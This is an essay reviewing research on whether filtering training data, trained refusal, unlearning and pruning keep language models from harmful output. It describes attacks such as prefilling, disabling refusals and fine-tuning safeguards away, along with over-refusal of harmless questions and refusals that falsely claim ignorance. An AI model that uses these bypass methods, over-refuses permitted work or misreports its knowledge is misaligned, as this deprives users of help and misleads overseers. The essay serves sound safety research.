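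The most dangerous of the three questions, the nephew's about poisoning his uncle and fooling the doctor, takes the least medical knowledge to refuse. A model could learn what is wrong with it from detective stories, most of which would remain in the training data after a filter removed medical content. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tests models on 1,100 high-risk medical requests, including categories for poisoning disguised as natural disease and poisoning that escapes forensic detection. If such a request states its purpose, a model could refuse it for that reason alone. But if the nephew asks only how much paracetamol damages the liver, as a nurse might, even a model with extensive medical knowledge could not tell why he wants to know.

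Recognizing the topic of a text works less well for moderation than for refusal. Suppose a member of a diabetes forum tells another to give up insulin and drink celery juice, and a pharmacist replies that this could kill him. Both posts are about medicine, so a model that recognizes only the topic must flag both or neither. If it flagged the pharmacist's reply, the only reason it could give him is that the post was about medicine.

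A blanket refusal is most useful when a developer is willing to give up the whole topic. That may be acceptable for a narrow area of weapons science, but a wider filter makes the model turn away more nurses and students. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could serve trusted users by training the missing subject back into a filtered model instead of training a second model from scratch.

However, a model can know a subject and still misjudge questions about it. In *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), models with unfiltered training data refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, apparently because the question resembled one about blowing up a house. Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the refusals. They then tested it on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. When the training refusals opened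 with a stock apology and then gave a reason, the model fully answered only 39 percent of these questions. When the refusals dropped the apology and named the particular problem, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", it answered 80 percent. Vaguer reasons about "this kind of behavior" raised the figure only to 66 percent.

With the more specific reasons, compliance with openly harmful requests rose slightly, from 2 percent to 4 or 5 percent, depending on the test. Still, the comparison suggests that a model judges cases better when its training data includes what is wrong with each one. For a harmful medical request, the specific reason is often a medical fact, such as why a dose is dangerous. A developer could add such reasons to a filtered model's fine-tuning data, but this would teach it some of the medicine that the filter removed.

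### "I don't know" and "I won't help"

People may decline to answer a question about nerve agents because they do not know the chemistry or because they object to the purpose. The two refusals sound alike until the questioner supplies a chemistry paper and asks for help following it. Then only those who object to the purpose still have a reason to refuse. It therefore matters which kind of refusal a model trained on filtered data learns.

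*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety inside six models, using 213 sets of four closely matched questions. A set might use the template "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" The model should say it doesn't know if the target is an invented person, and decline to help if the target is a real private individual. The other two questions are similar ones that it should answer.

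For each kind of refusal, the researchers averaged the difference in internal activity between the refused questions and their answerable counterparts:

d = average of [h(refused question) − h(answerable question)]

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the end of the question at a given layer, so d is a direction, like the toxicity direction in Li and colleagues' models. At the layer where the two directions were closest, the cosine of the angle between them was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. This corresponds to about 37 to 46 degrees, whereas two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart. "I don't know" and "I won't help" therefore share much of their internal representation. The difference is clearest in the last few layers, where one direction favors words such as "presently" and the other favors words such as "illegal" and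 "privacy". Son and colleagues describe this as a model committing to a refusal first and specifying the grounds later.

A probe trained to separate unsafe questions from their safe counterparts also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. A probe trained on the unanswerable questions was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on the unsafe ones, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. An internal signal that the model doesn't know an answer is therefore a poor guide to what it should refuse on principle.

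This gives some reason to doubt that Rathi and Radford's removal model learned to refuse requests because they are harmful. If it refuses because the words are unfamiliar, there is no particular reason to expect it to refuse a harmful request in familiar words, or to keep refusing once a user has explained the unfamiliar ones. But the evidence is indirect. Son and colleagues studied models with ordinary pretraining, and their unanswerable questions were mostly about things that do not exist. A model may respond differently to questions about a real subject that was filtered out of its training data. They also kept only sets on which all six models behaved as intended, which excluded borderline cases. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on a filtered model.

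### Whether an ignorant model admits it

Before any refusal training, Rathi and Radford's filtered chat models made up answers to medical questions. In the 15 answers the researchers print from these models, to five randomly chosen health questions, the models never said they didn't know. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the masked model answered "bullying, peer pressure, and social media". The document-filtered model listed *Salmonella* and undercooked eggs, which is also wrong but much easier to believe. A model with a little medical knowledge left may therefore mislead more people than one with none.

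Another question was how to tell a cold from Covid. All three filtered models wrote about low temperatures, apparently taking "cold" to mean cold weather. This shows a weakness in relying on a model to refuse questions about unfamiliar topics. Many medical questions use everyday words, so a model can mistake them for questions about a familiar topic and answer instead of refusing.

Larger models also make up answers after losing knowledge, according to experiments on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested nine unlearning methods with questions from the bioweapons exam WMDP-Bio. RMU, one of the best methods at removing knowledge, scrambles a model's internal activity on text about the unwanted subject. The resulting model declined only 1.36 percent of the questions it should no longer have been able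 to answer, compared with 1.85 percent for the original model. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because it endangered the heart, the RMU model invented a description.

After RMU, Gu and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training the model to say "I don't know", and it declined 63 percent of the questions. They then asked it whether it was really sure that it didn't know. It declined and then stood by its answer on only 26 percent of all the questions. This figure may understate the model's consistency, because the follow-up demanded a yes or no, and a model that replied "no" failed the test without having claimed to know anything.

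Training a model to say "I don't know" without first removing the knowledge was worse. The model often declined to answer, but it still picked the right answers on the multiple-choice version of the exam. Gu and colleagues call this masked knowledge. It is a trained refusal that misleadingly claims ignorance, and a user could not easily tell it from actual ignorance.

They had more success with a method called ReVa, which adjusts the model's internal activity instead of its wording. They took 20 questions that an unlearned model had already declined, recorded the direction in which its activity moved when it declined them, and trained it to move in that direction whenever the forgotten subject came up. This produced refusals that survived both rounds on 45 percent of the questions after RMU and on 63 percent after another unlearning method, which was the best result.

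In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle both images and text to forget invented people. One part of the training made the models less likely to produce a forgotten name, and a separate part taught them to say that they did not have the information. In one 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people fell from 62 to 5 percent. On a separate test set it fell only from 61 to 40 percent, so the model may have learned to hide some of what it still knew.

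Neither study filtered any pretraining data, and a model that never learned a subject may behave differently from one with damaged knowledge of it. A filtered model has no hidden answer that a follow-up question could reveal. But the botulism answers suggest that it will not say unprompted that it lacks the knowledge, and Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment suggests that a developer can train it to do so. The fine-tuning that taught their removal model to decline health questions could just as well have taught it to say "I don't know anything about medicine, so please ask someone who does".

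## Understanding a harm and being able to produce it

A model that moderates a forum or warns a pensioner about a scam has to understand harm, but it never has to threaten or cheat anyone. The ideal assistant might therefore understand harmful text without being able to produce it. Pretraining seems unlikely to produce such a model, because a model learns about abuse by predicting the next word of abusive text, which also trains it to write such text.

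Philosophers have debated a similar separation in people. Gilbert Ryle held that knowing how to do something, such as swim, is an ability and differs in kind from knowing that something is true. Stanley and Williamson (2001) replied in *Knowing How* that knowing how is one kind of knowing that. On such a view, a swimmer knows that a certain way of moving is a way to swim, but may grasp this fact in a practical form that nobody can pass on by describing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* discusses a patient called HM, who could not form new memories of facts after brain surgery but still got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. His case seems to favor Ryle, except that HM could not do the task until someone reminded him what it was. The distinction fits language models only loosely, since a model both explains a threat and produces one by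 writing. But it suggests an experiment in which researchers damage a model's ability to produce harm and test whether its understanding survives.

### Zeroing up to ten parameters in a million

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, did this with three open-weight assistants, Llama 3.1 8B and the versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They first disabled each model's refusals and had it answer 412 harmful requests. Then they scored every parameter by how far it supported those answers:

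score = w × ∂L/∂w

Here w is the parameter's value and L is the model's loss on the harmful answers, which is low when the model assigns them high probability. The slope ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss changes as w increases. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly the score with its sign reversed, so a parameter with a negative score supports the harmful answers. Most parameters have scores much closer to zero than −0.1, but a parameter would have that score if w were 0.5 and the slope were −0.2, and zeroing it would raise the loss by about 0.1. An increase of that size in the loss on a single answer would make the answer about 10 percent less likely.

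Some of the same parameters might also be needed for ordinary tasks, so the researchers scored all the parameters again on 412 harmless instructions and exempted the ones that mattered most there. They set the remaining top scorers from the first scoring to zero, which is called pruning. The pruned parameters made up about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 parameters in a model with 8 billion.

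The assistants refused most harmful requests even before pruning, so the researchers had to get around the refusals to see what the models could still produce. One method was prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and the model continues it. An automated scorer rated each answer from 0 to 1 on how compliant and usefully specific it was.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after pruning | Qwen2.5 14B, before and after pruning |
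|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1)* | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5)* | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests labeled harmful* | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests labeled harmless* | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |

*With prefilling.

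As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of randomly chosen parameters of similar size. This had almost no effect, so the choice of parameters mattered. Zeroing the selected parameters reduced the ability to produce harmful content far more than the ability to understand it.

The pruned models could still produce harmful content, however. When the researchers combined prefilling with disabled refusals, on a different set of requests, pruning lowered Llama's harmfulness score only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger pruned Qwen model still scored 0.46. Many of the failed answers under this attack were gibberish. When asked how to poison someone's food, the original Qwen 14B listed poisons, while the pruned version repeated a single letter.

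### Understanding behind a refusal

Orgad and colleagues describe the pruned models' understanding as largely intact, which is a generous reading of the table. Pruned Llama called almost a third of harmless requests harmful. Qwen's explanation score fell by 1.1 points, nearly as much as the 1.3 points it fell when the researchers deliberately pruned the parameters that supported explanations. The explanation test was also easy in one respect, because the researchers told the model that the request was harmful and asked only why.

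Without prefilling, the pruned models rarely explained why something was harmful. Llama refused every request to do so, up from half before pruning, and Qwen 14B's refusal rate rose from 1 percent to 99 percent. A forum moderator who asked one of these models why a post was threatening would probably get a refusal. The model still has the understanding in some sense, but the moderator would need a workaround such as prefilling to get the explanation.

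The researchers compare refusal to a gate in front of the model's other abilities. They could remove refusal by pruning five to seven neighboring layers, 11 to 16 percent of each model. No similarly narrow band of layers accounted for harmful answers, which seem to depend on parameters spread through much more of the model.

Removing refusals could also damage a model's understanding of harm without damaging its ability to produce harmful content. After a more destructive method removed its refusals, Qwen 14B wrote harmful answers fluently but gave absurd reasons why requests were harmful. For example, it objected to a request about pirating software partly because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates.

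The ability to recognize harm was the hardest to isolate. In Llama, the more the researchers pruned the parameters that supported it, the worse the model became at trivia and at writing coherently. They had more success with Qwen 14B, but the result is ambiguous because the pruned model answered "no" whenever they asked if a request was harmful. It may have stopped saying "yes" while still being able to recognize harmful requests. If recognizing harm depends mostly on general language ability, as the Llama result suggests, a model may be able to learn it without reading much abusive text.

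### Why production could be separated

The parameters that supported one kind of harmful answer also supported others. The researchers pruned models using requests from a single category, such as malware, after removing any requests that overlapped with the category they planned to test. Pruning for malware also greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. These subjects have little in common except that developers train models to refuse them.

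Safety training may make the ability to produce harmful content separable from a model's general ability. When the researchers allowed trivia accuracy to fall by up to 5 percentage points, pruning reduced the harmfulness of the Llama assistant's prefilled answers by 92.2 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for the base model. They also tested published checkpoints of OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. With refusals disabled and a loss of up to 10 points allowed, pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5 percent in the version fine-tuned on example answers and by 94.1 percent in the next version, which was also trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. The two versions differ in more than their safety training, so the comparison does not establish exactly what caused the change. Model size also seems to matter, since the researchers could not separate harmful answers from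 general ability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

All of these models had learned to produce harmful text before anyone pruned them, which limits what the experiment can contribute to the dispute over filtering. A developer can apparently remove much of that ability and leave most of the understanding, but the experiment does not show whether a model could gain the understanding without ever acquiring the ability.

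Factual knowledge did not separate in the same way. When the researchers pruned the parameters that supported correct trivia answers, the models' ability to produce harmful answers declined roughly in step with their trivia scores. Trivia covers almost every subject, so a narrower body of facts might be easier to remove without affecting other abilities. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that pruning could remove weapons science from a model, even if it made the model worse at writing weapons instructions.

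Other evidence suggests that the facts behind harmful answers stay in the pruned models. Fine-tuning on only 30 harmful examples restored much of their ability to produce such answers, and 30 examples are far too few to teach a model about malware, poisons and fraud. However, the recovered answers were often less useful than the originals. When both versions of Llama were asked, after this fine-tuning, to develop a tool for generating fake business reviews, the unpruned one listed features, while the pruned one gave the tool a name and a one-sentence description.

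Pruning also made the models more likely to refuse or apologize when asked about harmless topics close to forbidden ones. Llama refused 70.1 percent of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3 percent, presumably because its safety training had covered subjects such as insider trading. The Qwen models usually answered, but the 14-billion-parameter version apologized first 73 percent of the time. This kind of pruning also did not reliably prevent emergent misalignment, which seems to depend on different parameters. Orgad and colleagues present their work as a way to understand models, and say it is not yet a defense companies could deploy.

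### Recognizing harm and helping anyway

A model can also understand a harm and still help with it. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, scores recognition and refusal separately. It calls an answer "informed compliance" if it shows awareness of the danger but helps anyway, and a "blind refusal" if it declines without any sign that the model knows why. An ordinary attack success rate counts a blind refusal simply as a failed attack. Rathi and Radford's model that refused medical questions after learning almost no medicine was probably refusing blindly.

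Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, looked for the gap between recognition and refusal inside three models that can write code. They fine-tuned each model on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models fulfilled 8 to 31 percent of a set of harmful computer security requests before the fine-tuning and 97 to 98 percent afterward.

The researchers then trained probes to distinguish 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones, using the models' internal activity at the end of each request. They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would have an AUC of 1. In the late layers of all three fine-tuned models, the AUC stayed above 0.97, and the results for the original models were almost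 the same.

The researchers trained a new probe for each version of each model, so the probe scores show only that information about harmfulness was available in the fine-tuned models. They don't show that the models identified requests as harmful and then disregarded the harm. A model may have stopped using the information, or may never have used it in the way the probe does. The probes and the compliance test also drew on different collections of requests.

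*HARC* (2026) offers some evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate inside a model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers. The paper suggests that some jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, whether or not the harmfulness signal is still present.

A model may begin to refuse a request and still produce harmful content. In another experiment, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful code and measured how likely it was to open its answer with a refusal. For 32 requests, that probability was at least 90 percent, but the model still produced harmful content in 22 of those answers.

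To fix this, they included the same eight harmful requests in every step of fine-tuning. They trained the model to give a complete refusal to each one, and penalized changes in how it tended to begin its answers. Across five models and three tests, this lowered the average attack success rate from 95.08 to 23.05 percent. None of the eight requests was chosen to teach the model about malicious code, and so few cannot have added much to its knowledge of harm, so they preserved its habit of acting on what it already knew.

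### Translating a threat

A model that can recognize harmful content may also help with it, even without any tampering, when the content is part of an ordinary task. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to perform nine innocent-sounding tasks, such as summarizing or polishing, on 1,357 harmful texts written by an uncensored model. They judged the results with an automated moderation tool from OpenAI.

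Translation was the riskiest task, with harmful output in 51.2 percent of cases on average. Across all nine tasks, the rate was 35.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 38.9 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but only 4.3 percent for the much older and smaller Llama 3 8B. GPT-5.2's predecessor GPT-4 Turbo also had a lower rate, 21.7 percent, so more capable models do not necessarily produce harmful output less often.

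The researchers then asked six of the older models to check 94 hateful texts for safety before translating them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translations fell from 100 to 27.7 percent, and the other five models' rates fell below 5 percent. Each model's decision to translate or refuse matched its verdict on the text more than 93.5 percent of the time. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can tell harmful text from harmless text but do not always do so unprompted.

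That is plausible, but the same result would appear if the models had already recognized the hatred. An instruction to check for safety also implies that refusing is acceptable, and that permission might affect a model more than the check does. Probing the models during an ordinary translation would help separate the two explanations. Some of the failures do look like lapses of attention. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, produced a harmful translation 32.2 percentage points more often when a tenth of the text was hateful than when all of it was.

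Counting these translations as failures has a more basic problem. Chu and colleagues compare the models with professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to refuse work that could harm the public, such as material on weapon production. That comparison is fair for a weapons manual. But suppose a woman asks a model to translate the messages her former husband has been sending her in Portuguese. An accurate translation would contain his threats, so the moderation tool might well flag it, yet refusing would leave her unaware that she was in danger. If her former husband asks the model to translate his threats into English so that she will understand them, the model should refuse.

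To treat the two requests differently, the model has to recognize the messages as threats, and a model that can't might translate them for both people. This is the strongest part of the case for exposure. But a model that recognized the threats perfectly could still help the husband, as the fine-tuned coding models helped with requests that registered as harmful in their internal activity. It could also refuse the wife, as pruned Llama refused to explain why requests were harmful. Developers have to train the model separately to help the wife and refuse the husband, whatever it has read.

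## Ignorance and trained refusal as safeguards against jailbreaks and altered weights

If the model refuses to translate the husband's threats, he can try a jailbreak. If the model's weights are public, he can also fine-tune the refusals away or download a copy from someone who has done so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have made thousands of such copies. Filtering the training data would not stop him, because translating a threat takes no special knowledge. It might stop someone who wants help with a biological weapon, unless they paste the missing science into the prompt or let the model search the web for it. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering against all of these attacks in *Deep Ignorance*.

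### What the biology filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included extra scientific and instructional material. Their two-stage filter used a word list and a classifier. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, pick out the list's roughly 6,000 terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, and they trained the classifier on about 198,000 examples. Running both stages on the whole corpus added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

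The researchers trained one filtered model without any of the documents that the word list flagged. For another, they relaxed the filter during the last 50 billion tokens of training, keeping flagged documents that the classifier rated as harmless.

| Filter | Harder biology questions | Same subject, options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
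| Word list, with classifier in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The harder questions are those that remained in the WMDP-Bio exam after the researchers removed the ones other models could guess. For the next column, they measured how probable the model found each answer on its own, so that it could not compare the options. Guessing would score 25 percent on either test, which means that the raw scores understate the effect of the filter. A fairer measure counts only what a model scores above chance:

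share of knowledge kept = (filtered score − 25) / (unfiltered score − 25)

On the harder questions, the model with the relaxed filter kept half of the 18 points. Without the answer options, it kept only about a sixth. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would help even a model with no knowledge of biology.

Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. However, the unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable about biology, because the researchers stopped training once it scored 50 percent on the standard version of WMDP-Bio. The experiment therefore cannot show how much filtering would reduce the knowledge of a model that would otherwise know biology well.

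### Circuit breaking

These models were never fine-tuned as assistants, so they had no trained refusals to compare with filtering. The researchers instead compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining and had resisted tampering better than competing methods in earlier tests.

Circuit breaking adds small sets of new weights at several layers and trains them on two collections of text. If h is the model's internal activity on a passage before this training and h′ is its activity afterward, the aim is

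harmless text: h′ ≈ h

text on the unwanted subject: cos(h′, h) ≈ 0

Because the new activity is at right angles to the old, later layers no longer get the information they normally use to answer. The model therefore breaks down when the unwanted subject comes up and otherwise works as before. But the original weights still contain the knowledge.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
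| Sample questions and answers in the prompt | Helps somewhat | Helps more | Helps most |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Holds fairly well | Fails early | Holds, perhaps slightly better |
| A summary containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Fine-tuning and a summary together | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The attack with sample questions resembles a jailbreak, except that it tries to draw out knowledge instead of getting past a refusal. The researchers also had a program search for text that would make the models answer correctly, and filtering resisted this attack better than circuit breaking did on average. Neither attack measures how often a jailbreak would succeed against an ordinary assistant, but the results suggest that someone who gets past a filtered assistant's refusals will find much less of the knowledge that filtering is meant to remove.

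### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

In their main tampering test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers, the kind the exam questions came from. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little of this training.

Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, though the same fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' scores. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore disable the safeguard by accident. Further training can also remove trained refusal. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI describes rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, without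 making it less capable.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts the cost of a 10,000-step run at about $50 and estimates that an attacker could reverse the filter for less than $100. That estimate may be slightly too low, since the filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of the run. It also assumes that the attacker knows how to fine-tune a model and already has suitable text.

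O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing costs will not stop anyone, because a person who can run 100 training steps can run several thousand. They expect an attacker to have more trouble getting the text. The WMDP exams and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and the researchers think that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands. An attacker would not need the exams, which account for part of the $200,000, but WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in, and truly dangerous material would be harder to find or write. *Open Technical Problems*, which Casper and O'Brien both co-wrote, leaves open whether the need for data would hold an attacker back much.

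In a blog post about the study, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish resistance to tampering from robustness. They don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but they hope it will be enough against people who have little data.

### Giving the model the answer

To measure how much a summary in the prompt helps, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the summaries of 1,000 biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the relevant summary, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it. Circuit-broken models often failed even with the summary, because reading about the subject was enough to disrupt their internal activity.

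The two methods combine well because filtering leaves little knowledge in the weights for an attacker to recover, and circuit breaking stops the model from using what it reads. But an attacker who can change the weights can fine-tune the circuit breaking away and then supply the papers. No combination of defenses that the researchers tried withstood this attack.

The researchers also tried teaching the filtered models false biology. Claude rewrote the biology papers with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in the other, and the researchers mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training. The models then seemed slightly slower to learn the real biology during an attack, but their exam scores often went up. The researchers speculate that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

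The test with summaries probably exaggerates how much an attacker would gain from a filtered model. The researchers asked for questions that a nonexpert could easily answer with the summary, so anyone with the summary would hardly need the model. A real project would involve finding the right papers, noticing which ones contradict each other and working out why an experiment failed. *Open Technical Problems* points out that human experts are better than novices at searching the web for technical answers, and that the same may be true of models. Its authors knew of no direct test of this in large models.

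### Anthropic's and OpenAI's results

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. Filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. By the formula above, the filtered model kept two-thirds of its knowledge. Scores on other subjects, including ordinary chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model was less than 9 points above chance to begin with. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

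Their experience with classifiers shows how easily a filter can go wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, was the best of their classifiers at sorting artificial examples of harmful and harmless documents. Yet when they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial examples.

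OpenAI's findings on gpt-oss were less encouraging. Its researchers had halved several biology datasets in the model's training data, so they expected it to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this cut. After removing the refusals from both models, they found no such gap. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

This comparison is a better test of the halving than of filtering in general. If 10,000 documents explain a technique, halving leaves 5,000, and a model may need far fewer to learn it. OpenAI also filtered weapons material from gpt-oss's training data, but the comparison with o4-mini does not isolate the effect of those filters. O'Brien and colleagues' filter was much stricter.

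OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, assuming a computing budget in the millions of dollars and training the model on biology problems while it browsed the web. On four outside biology tests, the resulting model scored on average about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat the company's o3 model by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. OpenAI concluded that the model remained below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This result was reassuring about gpt-oss, but it is little evidence of the filter's effect, since an unfiltered version might also have stayed below that level.

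### Larger models

Testing a filter properly requires pretraining a model at least twice, which few researchers can afford at the size of a commercial assistant. In 2026 several teams instead trained series of smaller models and looked at how the results changed with size.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, leaving specialist text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp out of some training runs. As model size increased, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the missing subjects but kept up on everything else. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern with medicine. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, whereas a larger one learns more that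 is specific to each subject.

Larger filtered models also recovered less when the researchers fine-tuned them on about half a million tokens from each missing subject. This is a very small attack, and the researchers used the same amount for every model, even though the larger ones had trained on much more data.

The protein study found that filtering had a larger effect on bigger models too, but that an attacker could still undo it cheaply. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data, and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory measurements. Restoring the largest filtered model's ability to predict viral protein sequences cost $47 to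 $79 in computing time. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, describes filtering as effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable".

The least favorable result comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, the largest filtered model predicted the text of such papers as well as the unfiltered one. Smaller models needed about as much text, so size gave no extra protection. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had not caught up after 3,000 times as much. The tests may partly explain the difference, since a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they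 are written, while O'Brien and colleagues' exam questions asked for facts.

Glarou and Jaggi's own proposal is to use some of the removed documents as training in reverse. In simplified form, for a weight w, an ordinary training step is

w ← w − η × slope

and a suppression step is

w ← w + c × η × slope

The slope is that of the model's loss, as in Orgad and colleagues' pruning score. Here η sets the step size, and c makes the suppression steps larger. Ordinary steps make a text more predictable to the model, and suppression steps make it less so. After every 50 ordinary steps on the filtered corpus, the researchers took one suppression step on medical documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up. That is still a tiny amount of text, but it is about 20 times as much as with filtering alone, up from 3 times in the smallest model.

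### Whether a model can work out what it never read

Filtering would achieve little if a capable model could reconstruct the missing science from what remained, and some experiments suggest that models can combine scattered information. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned models on partial hints about a hidden concept. No single hint identified the concept, but the models worked it out and used it in new tasks. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of invented chatbots, then inferred which of them had produced certain examples in its training data. It could not do this for every behavior tested, and the smaller GPT-4o mini could not do it at all. If the ability improves with model size, filtering may be least effective for the most capable models.

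Results from models of increasing size suggest that larger models do not infer the knowledge filtered out of their training data. If they did, the filtered models should have started to catch up with the unfiltered ones as size increased, but they fell further behind. However, Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, which requires no long chain of reasoning, and even their largest model was tiny compared with today's leading assistants.

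Whether a model can reconstruct what a filter removed also depends on the kind of knowledge. A model can't work out exactly how much paracetamol damages the liver by reasoning alone, because that knowledge had to come from patients or experiments. The same is true of many laboratory details. General strategies are much easier to reconstruct, and so are skills closely related to ones the developer wants to keep. For example, a model that can find security flaws in order to repair them has most of what it needs to find flaws for an attacker.

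A defender of filtering can add that reconstructing the missing knowledge takes work, and that the person asking may have to guide the model. Someone who can tell a promising line of reasoning from a mistaken one already has some of the expertise the filter was meant to withhold. This argument gets weaker as models become better at checking their own reasoning, and it fails if the model can look up the answer.

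### What medicine and biodefense would lose

Some of the knowledge that helps someone spread a virus also helps others make a vaccine against it, so filtering it out of a model's training data can remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need. Published tests can miss this loss. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on general subjects and on school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genomics out of both tests because these overlapped too much with the exam on biological threats. A vaccine researcher could therefore find the filtered model useless even if it scored well on both.

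Glarou and Jaggi did measure the damage to a neighboring subject. In their largest model, filtering out medical documents raised the loss on correct answers by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology questions (about a third as much), and only 0.03 for general questions. With suppression, the increases were 4.09 for medicine and 0.59 for biology, so most of the additional damage was to medicine, the intended subject.

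One reply is that a company can give the knowledge back to people it trusts, through the restricted database O'Brien and colleagues suggest or by retraining a filtered model on the missing material. Rathi and Radford think a developer could do this retraining reasonably efficiently. Either way, somebody has to decide who counts as trusted, and a doctor at a small clinic may find it harder to qualify than a researcher at a national laboratory.

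Roland and colleagues propose a model with removable parts. They add a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject, so that the layer computes

output = core(h) + m₁ × virology(h) + m₂ × cybersecurity(h) + …

Here h is the activity coming into the layer, and each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. A company could switch the module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else, or delete it before releasing the weights.

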